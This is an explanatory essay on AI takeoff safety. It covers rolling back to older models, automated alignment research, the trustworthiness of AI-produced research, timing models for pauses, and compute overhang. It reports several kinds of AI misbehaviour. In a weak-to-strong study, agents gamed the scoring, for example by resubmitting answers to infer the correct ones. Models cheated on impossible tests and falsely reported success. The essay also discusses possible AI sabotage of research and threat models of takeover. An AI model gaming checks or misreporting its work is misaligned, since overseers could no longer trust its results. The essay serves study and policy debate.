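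With a perfect probe, researchers could confirm that a model believed a scenario was real and then see what it did. But they still couldn't observe how a model behaves when it correctly believes that it could take over. They could try to convince a weaker model that it had the chance, but a model that falls for this may differ in important ways from one capable enough to succeed.

### When going back stops being possible

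All of this matters much less if people can return to an older model whenever something goes wrong. Whether they can depends on more than how intelligent the new one is. Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI could permanently disempower people:

- A single AI agent could take over alone.
- Several agents could take over if they coordinated, and they are able to.
- Several agents could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short time.
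- The same could happen over a long time, if people failed to correct each case.

He thinks people may be able to prevent the first by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist any one agent. The second is harder to prevent, because people would probably need other AI agents for much of the resistance, and those agents might join in. A gradual loss of power leaves more time for correction than a sudden one. The point of no return therefore depends on how much AI is running, how well computer systems resist attack and whether agents can communicate unobserved. People can work on all of these before a takeoff.

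Yudkowsky objects that if a plan to set AIs against each other fails, everyone dies and nobody gets to try again. That is true, but a good plan could make failure less likely or postpone it, giving people time to learn more.

Going back to an earlier model could become difficult long before AI could take over. People have to notice a fault in the new model while they can still act on it, keep an intact copy of the old model that the new one can't alter, and control every computer on which the new one runs. If someone has stolen a copy of the new model, shutting down the company's own machines doesn't remove it, and the old model may be too weak to defend against it. The old model also has to be free of the fault, which is uncertain if traits can pass between generations without showing in behaviour. Finally, people have to manage without the work the new model was doing.

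These conditions can fail without any hostile intent. Engineers could fix faults in the Viking 1 lander from Earth by sending it new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they couldn't send a correction. Similarly, an AI agent told to tidy up a company's storage might delete the older models, or the tools for restoring them, because nothing was using them.

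A company can come to depend on a new model even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose it replaces its model every three months, and each model writes software that only models at least as capable can maintain. After a year, going back four generations would mean giving up most of that software. The company could still do it, but with every release it would have more to lose and be more tempted to patch a fault and keep using the current model.

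People can test some of this now. A company could switch its agents back to the previous model for a week, without warning its staff, and see what breaks. It could also check that the stored copies still run and that nobody needs the newest model to restore them. This drill would show whether the company could switch back when nothing resists, but not what a hostile system would do to prevent it.

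## Whether AI can do the safety research in time

Some safety work has to wait for systems that don't exist yet, so people would have to do it during the takeoff, when they have the least time. The usual answer is automated alignment research, in which AI systems propose, run and interpret the experiments. A company that runs thousands of AI researchers could assign some of them to alignment problems, so the process that speeds up capability would speed up safety too.

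### The plan and the companies that rely on it

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that people might not need to solve alignment once and for all if they could build a system that helps them find better alignment techniques. A year later this became the plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he said the team would build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem. He expected AI to take over running experiments anyway, so he saw the team's job as automating the choice of what to investigate.

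OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had already secured, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

OpenAI kept the plan after the team ended. In September 2026 it said that one reason to build an automated researcher was the hope of solving alignment. It also admitted that it does not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace. On the same day, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that automated research must focus on alignment, and that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His strongest reason for training smarter models quickly is the need to defend against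 other AI. Kahn calls this argument circular.

Anthropic says that how alignment gets solved under full self-improvement is among the things it is least sure about. Its models might discover solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they find none. But the rare faults in today's models might instead compound as each model builds the next.

### Whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one

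In April 2026 Anthropic published the best-known test of the plan so far, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. People will be in the weaker model's position if AI becomes more capable than they are.

The weak teacher was a small language model with half a billion adjustable numbers, and the strong student had four billion. Their task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The teacher did better than chance but made many mistakes, and a student that simply copies its judgements learns some of the mistakes as well. Wen and colleagues scored each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

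$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score if trained on correct answers} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers were right 80% of the time, a method that got the student to 70% would recover half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each on its own isolated computer, and shared findings and code through a forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 97% for about $18,000.

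The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human researchers. If they worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours together, about a seventh of the agents' 800. They were also adjusting old methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But 800 hours of human research would cost $120,000 at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid in a later study, and would take two people about ten weeks of full-time work.

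People still chose the problem, built the data, designed the score and gave each agent a different broad direction to start from. Without different starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly. More detailed instructions didn't help, and agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that planned their own work.

The agents also exploited the scoring, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

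- On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could do well without learning anything from the teacher.
- On programming problems, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or worked out which model had written each one and how reliable that model was.
- They trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They changed one answer at a time, resubmitted the whole set and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

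When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat data, which was harder to exploit, for the main result, and tested two of the methods on other data. The best method also worked on maths and programming, while the other worked on maths but failed on programming. The 97% may still be somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked, but the best method's success on other data suggests that most of the gain was real.

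A method that had earlier recovered 78% of the gap worked poorly on a full-sized model. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they applied it badly, since they tried only the simplest way of getting the model's own answers. They also warn that the agents' methods tend to rely on peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

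A more basic limit is that Wen and colleagues needed the correct answers to compute the score. People supervising an AI more capable than themselves would often not have them. They could test a method on problems whose answers they know and hope it works on others, but the agents could not verify whether it does.

A later experiment came closer to the situation in a takeoff. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten known faults in small models, also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect score. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of the gap in the released model.

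This is one step of the process Leike had in mind, in which a weaker model improves the conduct of a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the same score that the researchers reported, and that score covered only the ten faults. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive later training on other tasks, which a successor in a takeoff would certainly get.

### Why capability may speed up more

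Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. Lermen argues that capability research has many such scores and alignment research has few. On one standard test of fixing bugs in real software, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. A model has to fix the bugs to pass that kind of test, but it can pass a test of honesty by pretending to be honest. Alignment also involves open questions that experiments alone can't settle, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to give conflicting orders.

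Pachocki agrees that present training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Chen and colleagues add the problem of how long tests take. Each of their training runs took about half an hour, so one machine could complete up to 48 a day. But some serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took two days, the same machine would need more than three months to try 48 methods, however quickly the agents proposed them.

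The best reply comes from Carlsmith's April 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it. For some research, they only check whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they ask whether the experiment was sound, whether the explanation fits the data, and what it predicts. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue about the work.

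Capability research has more simple numerical measures, but Carlsmith points out that much alignment research is ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. Alignment experiments run at computer speed, and many need less compute than capability experiments. Companies also have reason to make AI good at science that is hard to score, because they want to sell AI to biologists and engineers. Carlsmith is much less confident about conceptual research, where people have argued for centuries without agreeing.

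AI agents probably do speed up capability research more than alignment research, but the size of the gap depends on the problem. They may speed up alignment work as much as capability work when a fault has a good public test, but hardly at all when the question is whether a new system would seize power if it could. An average would hide this difference, and a safe takeoff may need answers to both kinds of question.

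### Trusting the AI that does the research

An AI's evidence that its successor is safe is only as reliable as the AI itself, and people need alignment research to establish that the AI is honest and competent. The same circularity arises in Good's condition and in AI oversight, even without deliberate deception.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), warns that AI could produce research that is wrong but looks convincing to everyone, including the AI that wrote it, even without deliberate sabotage. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Current models already oversell their work. When developers set impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%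 of its attempts.

Studies that are each sound can also lead to a false conclusion when combined. Suppose ten studies each find that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and a flaw in that theory would make them all wrong, then a 10% chance that the theory is false means at least a 10% chance that all ten are wrong. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share an assumption, and reviewers have no formula for how much the agents' errors overlap.

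In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone ran such an experiment.

Carlsmith thinks people can escape the circle because they don't have to begin by trusting a superintelligence. They need an AI about as good at alignment research as the best human experts. They can judge it partly by its work and partly by what they know about the system that produced it, much as a detective believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect couldn't have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. His route has three steps:

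1. Use AI for experimental alignment research, which people can check by examining the data and repeating the experiments.
2. Use a great deal of that research to improve the methods of checking. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can recover those results with the model's help.
3. Use the improved methods to judge AI's work on the conceptual questions.

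This works only if people can complete the first two steps without relying on conceptual research they can't check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can, and compares the task to building an AI that can do physics, which doesn't require its builders to do much physics.

Deliberate sabotage would make all this harder, since an AI could hide errors or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thought the models of early 2025 were quite unlikely to be plotting against their developers, and that the first AIs able to do expert alignment research might be similar. If those AIs did plot, people might detect the plotting and train it away. As a last resort, they might confine such an AI and use only work they could check very thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would accept it only for a short time, until the research made it possible to rule out plotting in later systems.

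Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues are far more hopeful about work that people can check. They also agree with him that deciding whether a body of evidence shows a system is safe takes judgement, but they differ over how much of that judgement people can supply themselves. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested are a bad sign, because they ran hundreds of experiments without trouble and then drew poor conclusions from them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a better test, in which one group of agents hides errors in a body of research while people and other agents try to find them.

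This circularity keeps people involved in the slowest part of the work, because someone has to check each step before relying on it for the next. It doesn't prove that the plan must fail.

### Ten times faster against three times faster

Suppose a safety task would take three years at today's pace, and AI would reach a dangerous level of capability in five. Without automation, people finish the task two years early. Now suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast and alignment research three times as fast. Nobody has measured these two figures, and they serve only as an illustration. The safety task takes

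$$\frac{3 \text{ years}}{3} = 12 \text{ months}$$

and the dangerous level arrives after

$$\frac{5 \text{ years}}{10} = 6 \text{ months}$$

Safety research is three times as fast as before, yet when the dangerous systems arrive it is only half done.

If alignment would take three years at today's pace and capability five, alignment finishes first only if its speedup is more than three fifths of capability's. With capability research moving at ten times today's pace, alignment research would have to move at more than six times. If both moved ten times as fast, alignment would take about three and a half months, and its lead would shrink from two years to about ten weeks.

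An early start also helps. If the speed-up began after people had worked on the task for two years and two months at today's pace, they would finish just in time. The speed-up makes alignment research three times faster but capability progress ten times faster, so more alignment research gets done for the same advance in capability before the speed-up than after it.

A company could also move compute and people from capability to alignment. Suppose it starts with 10% of each on alignment. The table shows how many months it would then take to finish the task and to reach the dangerous level. In the middle columns, doubling the resources doubles the progress. In the last two, doubling them multiplies progress by only 1.6, because some effort is duplicated.

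| Share on alignment | Safety task | Dangerous level | Safety task, with duplication | Dangerous level, with duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 20% | 6 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 4 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 10.8 | 3.9 | 9.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from faster alignment work. Raising alignment's share of resources from 10% to 30% triples it, while capability's share falls by less than a quarter. In this example, a company could therefore change the outcome without giving up most of its lead. At 20%, the share OpenAI once promised, the result depends on how much effort researchers duplicate.

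The two kinds of research also overlap more than the table shows. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI, so some of the resources moved to alignment would also speed up capability progress.

Companies may not move resources to alignment at all, as the Superalignment team found. Compute that a safety rule frees also tends to go back into ordinary research. In August 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the following week, researchers used 59% less compute for reinforcement learning on models of that class, but increased use on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. A company that wants the compute to go to alignment has to assign it there. If only one company does so, its rivals could still reach the dangerous level in six months.

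Extra resources also can't speed up everything. Suppose one of the three years consists of work that people must do at their own pace, such as judging the evidence. The task then takes at least twelve months, regardless of resources. Even if the company puts half of its resources into alignment, its AI reaches the dangerous level in less than eleven months. The company could finish in time only if it slowed capability research further or had done that year's work before the takeoff began.

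## What a delay would buy, and when to take it

In the example where capability research speeds up tenfold and safety research threefold, the safety task still needs six months of work when AI reaches the dangerous level. If the company stopped its capability research for that long and kept its AI safety researchers working, they would finish just in time. A delay helps whenever safety work makes progress while capability stands still. Anyone who thinks timing can't matter has to believe that safety work would make no progress however long it continued, or that the delay would do enough damage to cancel the benefit.

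### Four ways to change the timing

A timing intervention is any measure that changes when or how fast a takeoff happens. The simplest is to delay the start. A government might ban companies from letting agents train new models until 2035. People would have more years to prepare, but the takeoff would be just as fast once it began.

A speed limit makes each round longer. If successors arrive every three months but people need six months to study each one, a rule that made developers wait six months between systems would let people keep up. A ten-year delay would let them keep up only if they used the time to get faster at studying AI systems.

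A pause at a set level of ability lets AI improve until it can, for example, do all AI research, and then holds it there. This gives people time to work with one particular system, which can help them with safety research. But they have to know when AI has reached that level, which may be hard, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold suggests.

People could also change the order in which technologies arrive. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe proposes pausing frontier work on general AI and moving the investment to defensive systems and "tool AI". If software companies had proved their programs secure before agents learned to attack them, the break-ins of 2026 would have been harder. But the same family of models can be good at both defence and attack, as Claude's security proofs and break-ins showed.

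### How long people now alive should wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long a delay should last, counting only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, instead of 40.

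A simple version of the model needs four quantities. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one (1/1400). Let $P$ be the chance that a launch now would kill everyone, and let $s$ be the yearly rate at which safety research lowers $P$ while people wait.

If people launch now, each of them survives with probability $1-P$ and then lives $1/m_1$ years on average, which gives an expected $(1-P)/m_1$ years. Suppose they wait a short time $h$ instead. They live those $h$ years, reach the launch with probability $1-m_0h$, and then face a lower risk of $P(1-sh)$. The expected number of years is now

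$$h + (1-m_0h)\,\frac{1-P+sPh}{m_1}$$

Waiting is better if this is larger than $(1-P)/m_1$. Ignoring terms in $h^2$, which are tiny, that happens when

$$P > \frac{m_0-m_1}{s+m_0}$$

People should therefore wait until the risk has fallen to the value on the right, and then launch. Bostrom gets the same answer in an appendix by finding the launch date that maximises expected years of life. If the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls exponentially, the best wait is

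$$t^* = \frac{1}{s}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(s+m_0)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

With a starting risk of 50%, the results are:

| Risk halves every | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of surviving both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 88% |
| 5 years | 15% | 8.8 years | 68% |
| 50 years | 62% (already lower) | none | 50% |

These figures agree with the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which give a delay of 3.9 years if the risk falls by 50% a year, 9.4 years at 10% a year, and an immediate launch at 1% a year. The wait is short when progress is fast because the work is soon done, and also when progress is very slow, because people would die of other causes before the launch became much safer.

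In the middle row, people launch while there is still a 15% chance that doing so kills everyone. They launch this early largely because success is expected to give them 1,400 years of life. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the same rule would have people wait more than 16 years and launch at a risk of about 5%.

How long a person should want to wait also depends on how many years they have left to live. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and halves every five years. Someone with ten years left should want to wait about 16 months, and someone with sixty years left more than eleven years.

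### What it would mean for timing not to help

If safety research achieves nothing, $s$ is zero and the right-hand side of the rule becomes $1-m_1/m_0$, or about 97%. People should then launch at once if the risk is lower than that and never if it is higher, so no date in between is ever best. In this model, claiming that no choice of date could help therefore amounts to claiming that $s=0$.

A small positive $s$ can be enough to make waiting worthwhile if the starting risk is high. At a starting risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile only if research can halve the risk in about seven years or less. At 50%, the limit is 29 years, and at 90%, it is about 350 years. Someone who puts the risk at 90% and still thinks delay is useless must believe that centuries of research would not halve it, or that waiting itself makes things worse.

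There is some evidence that $s$ isn't zero. Anthropic's changes to training eliminated blackmail in its tests within about a year. But $s$ measures how fast the risk of catastrophe falls, and nobody knows how much of that risk comes from faults that people can already test for.

Bostrom also adds more realistic preferences to the model one at a time: a 3% yearly discount on future benefits, a life twice as good after a successful launch, and a reluctance to gamble with one's life. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years whichever of these are included. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait starts at zero, rises to 29 years with the discount, returns to zero with the better life, and ends at about 4 years with the reluctance to gamble. The model's results are stable if safety research is fast, but people who argue over a long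 delay usually disagree about whether the research is fast.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to counting only the years of life of people now alive. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, pointed out that people also care about their children's lives and about the world not ending. Another reader wrote that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this way of counting as the whole truth and studied it as one part of a more complicated view.

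He had left future generations for later work, but the simple rule can be adapted to include them. Now the question is whether humanity survives, so $m_0$ becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys it. Assume that a successful launch would make this chance negligible afterwards, so that $m_1$ is about zero. If the future could last millions of years, losing a few decades of it hardly matters compared with reaching it at all. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the background risk is 0.1% a year and the risk from a launch starts at 50%:

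| Risk halves every | Best wait, counting people now alive | Best wait, counting future generations |
|---|---|---|
| year | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 5 years | 8.8 years | 31 years |
| 50 years | none | 145 years |

The waits are longer because a year's delay carries a 0.1% risk of extinction for humanity, compared with a 2.5% risk of death for each living person. In the last row, the same facts about AI support an immediate launch on one view and a wait of nearly 150 years on the other. A background risk of 1% a year would shorten the 31-year wait to about 14 years, so someone who thinks engineered pandemics or nuclear war are very dangerous has less reason to wait.

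This disagreement is about values, so further research on AI won't settle it. But on both views, waiting is useless if $s$ is zero, and waiting for years can be worthwhile if safety research works reasonably fast.

### Moving fast and pausing near the end

So far $s$ has been constant, but Bostrom thinks that safety research will go fastest just after developers build a system capable of general intelligence and before they deploy it widely. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems or work on theory, and the theory may turn out to concern the wrong kind of machine. This happened to research on AIs that act only on proofs, because companies built neural networks instead. Once the system exists, researchers can examine it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall".

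In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. A risk of 50% would fall to about 26% in the first 1.3 years, but only to 20% over the next five. At these rates, the best pause is 1.3 years. If safety research advances by only 5% a year before the system exists, it is even better to build the system sooner and then pause, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

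The advice follows from rates that Bostrom chose and nobody has measured. He also assumes there is no danger before launch, so researchers in his model can study the finished system for as long as they like without risk. Claude's break-ins came well before anyone would have called the models superintelligent. If a system could take over while researchers were still examining it, the best time to pause would be before it existed.

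In another version of the model, developers don't know how risky their system is and learn about it from tests. The risk starts at one of seven levels from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. Developers then do best by choosing a rule, such as launching after enough passes, instead of fixing a date. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait by about two years and raise the risk slightly. The gains are modest because the tests are infrequent and weak. The tests would be weaker still if the system recognised them and behaved well in them.

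### The case for pausing at once

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, disagrees with people who want to pause later. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Grace (2026) lists the reasons she usually hears for waiting: a later pause would give safety researchers better AI to work with, the world will tolerate only so much pausing and shouldn't use up that tolerance early, a pause that proved unnecessary would cause a backlash, and present models aren't dangerous.

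Grace replies that stopping takes time, during which AI would keep improving. She thinks that pausing once would make it easier to pause again, because people would have the machinery and would no longer believe a pause was impossible. The public already dislikes AI but feels powerless, and a successful pause would show people that their institutions can control technology. She also thinks it would be far too late to begin once everyone was confident the models were dangerous.

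An international stop would be especially slow to arrange. *Stop AI now* describes a likely sequence in which the US government decides to stop, reaches an agreement with China and perhaps a few other countries, and then brings in the rest of the world. If AI can go from being useful for safety research to being dangerous in six months, as in the earlier example, governments would have to start this process well before AI became useful for that research.

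Michael Dickens makes a related argument about pausing when AI reaches human level, by which he means that it can do most jobs as well as skilled people. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, gives four reasons:

- Such AI would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard against stopping.
- It would also be good at AI research. If one person in a garage could do the work of a team of PhDs, secret research would be much harder to catch.
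- A leading company that planned to stop at the last moment would have to judge the danger while facing a certain loss if it stopped, and would be tempted to decide that it was safe to go on.
- The economy and society might have changed so much that a plan made in advance would no longer fit.

On the other side, Dickens also says that AI might by then have taken so many jobs that the public would demand a pause. He adds that the two dates may be the same, because AI could reach human level before governments agree on anything.

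Critics of Grace's essay doubted that practice helps. One wrote that after the Covid measures, people may be less willing to accept measures against the next pandemic. Others complained that "pause now" could mean anything from a limit on the size of training runs to a ban on data centres. If only one country or company pauses, its lead over the others limits how long it can stop without falling behind. One reader cited US government controls on Anthropic's Fable model as a sign that governments can act quickly. Another answered that stopping public use while development continues may be worse than doing nothing.

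Bostrom and Grace are partly answering different questions. Bostrom works out when a pause would do the most good if people could choose it freely, while Grace asks when they would be able to get one. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and people can pause for 1.3 years. At Bostrom's rates, a pause now, with safety research advancing by 5% a year, would lower the risk to about 47%, while a pause after the system exists would lower it to 26%. If people could have only one of these pauses, and the early one was certain, the late one would still be the better choice if it had more than about a 13% chance of happening.

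But it might be possible to have both an early pause and a late one. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a late pause if nobody pauses now. An early pause would then lower the overall risk unless it cut that chance to below about 18%. Grace expects an early pause to raise the chance. One of her critics thought the chance was equally likely to go up or down, and on that estimate an early pause is a reasonable bet unless the possible fall is much larger than the possible rise. This calculation relies on Bostrom's windfall, the faster safety research that becomes possible once the system exists. Without that windfall, a late pause would have no advantage over an early one and would be harder to get.

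### The jump when a pause ends

A common objection to any pause is overhang, the unused chips and ideas that pile up during it and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for a year but nothing else. According to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose also that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, which is a factor of $2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$ a year. The first training run after the ban could then have

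$$3.3 \times 2.8 \approx 9$$

times the effective compute of the last one before it. After two years the factor would be about 87, and after five years about 70,000.

The one-year figure isn't very sensitive to the estimate of chip growth. That estimate ranges from 2.7 to 4.1, which gives a jump of 8 to 12. Epoch AI has more recently found that additions of new capacity grow about 2.5-fold a year, which would make the jump 7. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown faster, at about 5-fold a year. If companies returned to that trend immediately, the jump would be about 14.

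Without a ban, a company that released a model every six months would have gone through the same ninefold growth in two steps of about three times each, so the ban would only combine them into one. This is bad for safety if people learn mainly from small steps between systems, but the company could train and study a few intermediate models on the way up.

The long-range figures are also too high, because they assume that trends would continue during a delay. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, and researchers would find fewer new algorithms if they couldn't try them at scale.

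A pause can cover more than training, and then much less piles up:

| What continues during a one-year pause | Jump at the end |
|---|---|
| Chip production and research on algorithms | about 9 times |
| Chip production only | 3.3 times |
| Research on algorithms only | 2.8 times |
| Neither | none |

Even the last row needs a qualification. Epoch AI found that the leading AI companies use much less than all of the world's AI compute, so a company could train a much larger model after a pause by buying or renting chips from other users, without anyone making new ones. The wider bans are also harder to enforce, particularly on research that needs only a few computers.

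People could avoid the sudden step by lifting a pause gradually. Suppose that after a one-year ban, a limit on the size of training runs tripled every three months, whereas training runs had previously tripled in size every six. Companies would make up the lost growth over the following year. It is uncertain whether they would catch up at all. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple possibilities and concludes that the truth lies somewhere between them. In one, companies return to an underlying curve once the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate and stays behind for good.

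The historical evidence gives some support to the second possibility. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* concludes that there are none. A follow-up found a partial case in land speed records, where the catching up did not last. It also found a slight resemblance in the US navy between the world wars, though that probably had more to do with politics than with technology. Some readers thought nuclear power was an example, since engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that countries have hardly built. But the industry also lost workers and factories, so it would be unlikely to catch up fully if the rules changed.

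This history may be a poor guide to AI. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, so they stop advancing when that research stops. A comment on the AI Impacts article points out that AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause because other industries also want better chips.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause less useful than it first appears from the claim that it makes a pause worse than none. The second claim needs much more evidence. If companies catch up completely after a pause, AI is only as capable as it would have been anyway, and people have had extra time to prepare. The pause does harm only if the danger from one large step in capability outweighs everything people learned in that time.

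Racing ahead doesn't avoid overhang either. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that if training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, the chips used for training can run many copies once training ends. The first AI able to do all AI research might therefore start with thousands of copies working alongside it, even without a pause.

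### Other ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several are about credibility. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. If campaigners' demands for a pause are ignored and no disaster follows, people may take their later warnings less seriously. The campaign could also turn AI into a partisan issue, radicalise some of its supporters, or lead companies to push safety researchers aside. A pause in 2023 might well have looked pointless. Fewer people would see a pause that way after the break-ins of 2026, although a long quiet period could change that.

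A pause could also push development underground or to less careful companies and countries. If the rules exempted national security, armed forces could take over the most advanced research, with less public scrutiny and more interest in weapons. Badly written rules might add paperwork without making anything safer, and enforcing strict ones could make governments more authoritarian.

Some of the harm would come from the waiting itself. The world would still face the dangers of existing AI, and other dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced. A recession caused by the pause could make countries more hostile to each other.

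Bostrom gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Different items also apply to different kinds of pause. The leading company could use up its lead on extra safety work without a new regulator, and that pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. But Bostrom estimates current leads at a few months, so this kind of pause might be too short even for the six months of safety work in the earlier example. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. An international ban could close those loopholes, but it is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent.

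A temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water and keeps putting it off. On launch day the danger is immediate and the benefits are distant, so the people in charge postpone the launch, and they can reason the same way on the next date. One critic of Grace's essay expects a regulator to do the same, because an agency whose only job is to prevent accidents gains nothing by allowing the technology. Another reader thought a pause would have no chance without agreed conditions for ending it.

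Governments could set an expiry date to keep the pause from becoming permanent, but it would then end whether or not the safety work was finished, and companies would know how long to stockpile chips. Governments could instead end the pause when a system passes agreed safety tests, which would tie the delay to its purpose. But if nobody could devise a test that a capable system wouldn't recognize as a test, governments would have to choose between a permanent ban and a launch based on evidence they didn't trust.

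## Whether a slowdown could be agreed and kept

A rule for ending a pause is useful only if companies and governments can pause at all. Many people accept that a delay would help but think it is impossible, because some rival will always keep going.

### Vinge's claim about competition

Vinge argued in 1993, in the same essay that called confinement impractical, that if superhuman machine intelligence can happen, it will. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood and feared the danger, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage. He thought a country that banned the work would only ensure that somebody else did it first.

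That may be a good reason to think that somebody will build such machines eventually, but it is a much weaker reason to think that nobody can change when that happens. Suppose that each year there is a 50% chance that somebody starts a takeoff. The average wait is then two years. If an agreement cuts the chance to 5% a year, the average wait is twenty years, although somebody still starts a takeoff in the end. In one case from Bostrom's model, the best wait was 3.9 years. The chance of getting that far without a takeoff would be about 82% with the agreement, compared with 7% without it.

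Vinge also assumes that whoever reaches a takeoff first will benefit. If nobody can control a takeoff, winning the race brings no advantage, so competitors who believed his whole argument would have little reason to race. They race because they think the risk is small, or because they expect their rivals to think so.

### When holding back pays

A simple example shows how much depends on the risk. Two companies share a future worth 100 points. If they both hold back or both race, each gets half, but a company that races alone gets 90. Holding back is safe, while any race carries a risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The expected results are:

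| Risk in a race | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 72 for the racer, 8 for the other | 40 each |
| 50% | 50 each | 45 for the racer, 5 for the other | 25 each |

At a 20% risk, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 40 instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI companies. At a 50% risk, each company does better by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. An agreement to hold back then requires only a reliable way for the companies to check on each other. At 20%, it also requires a penalty for cheating of more than 22 points, or more than 44 if inspectors catch only half of the cheats.

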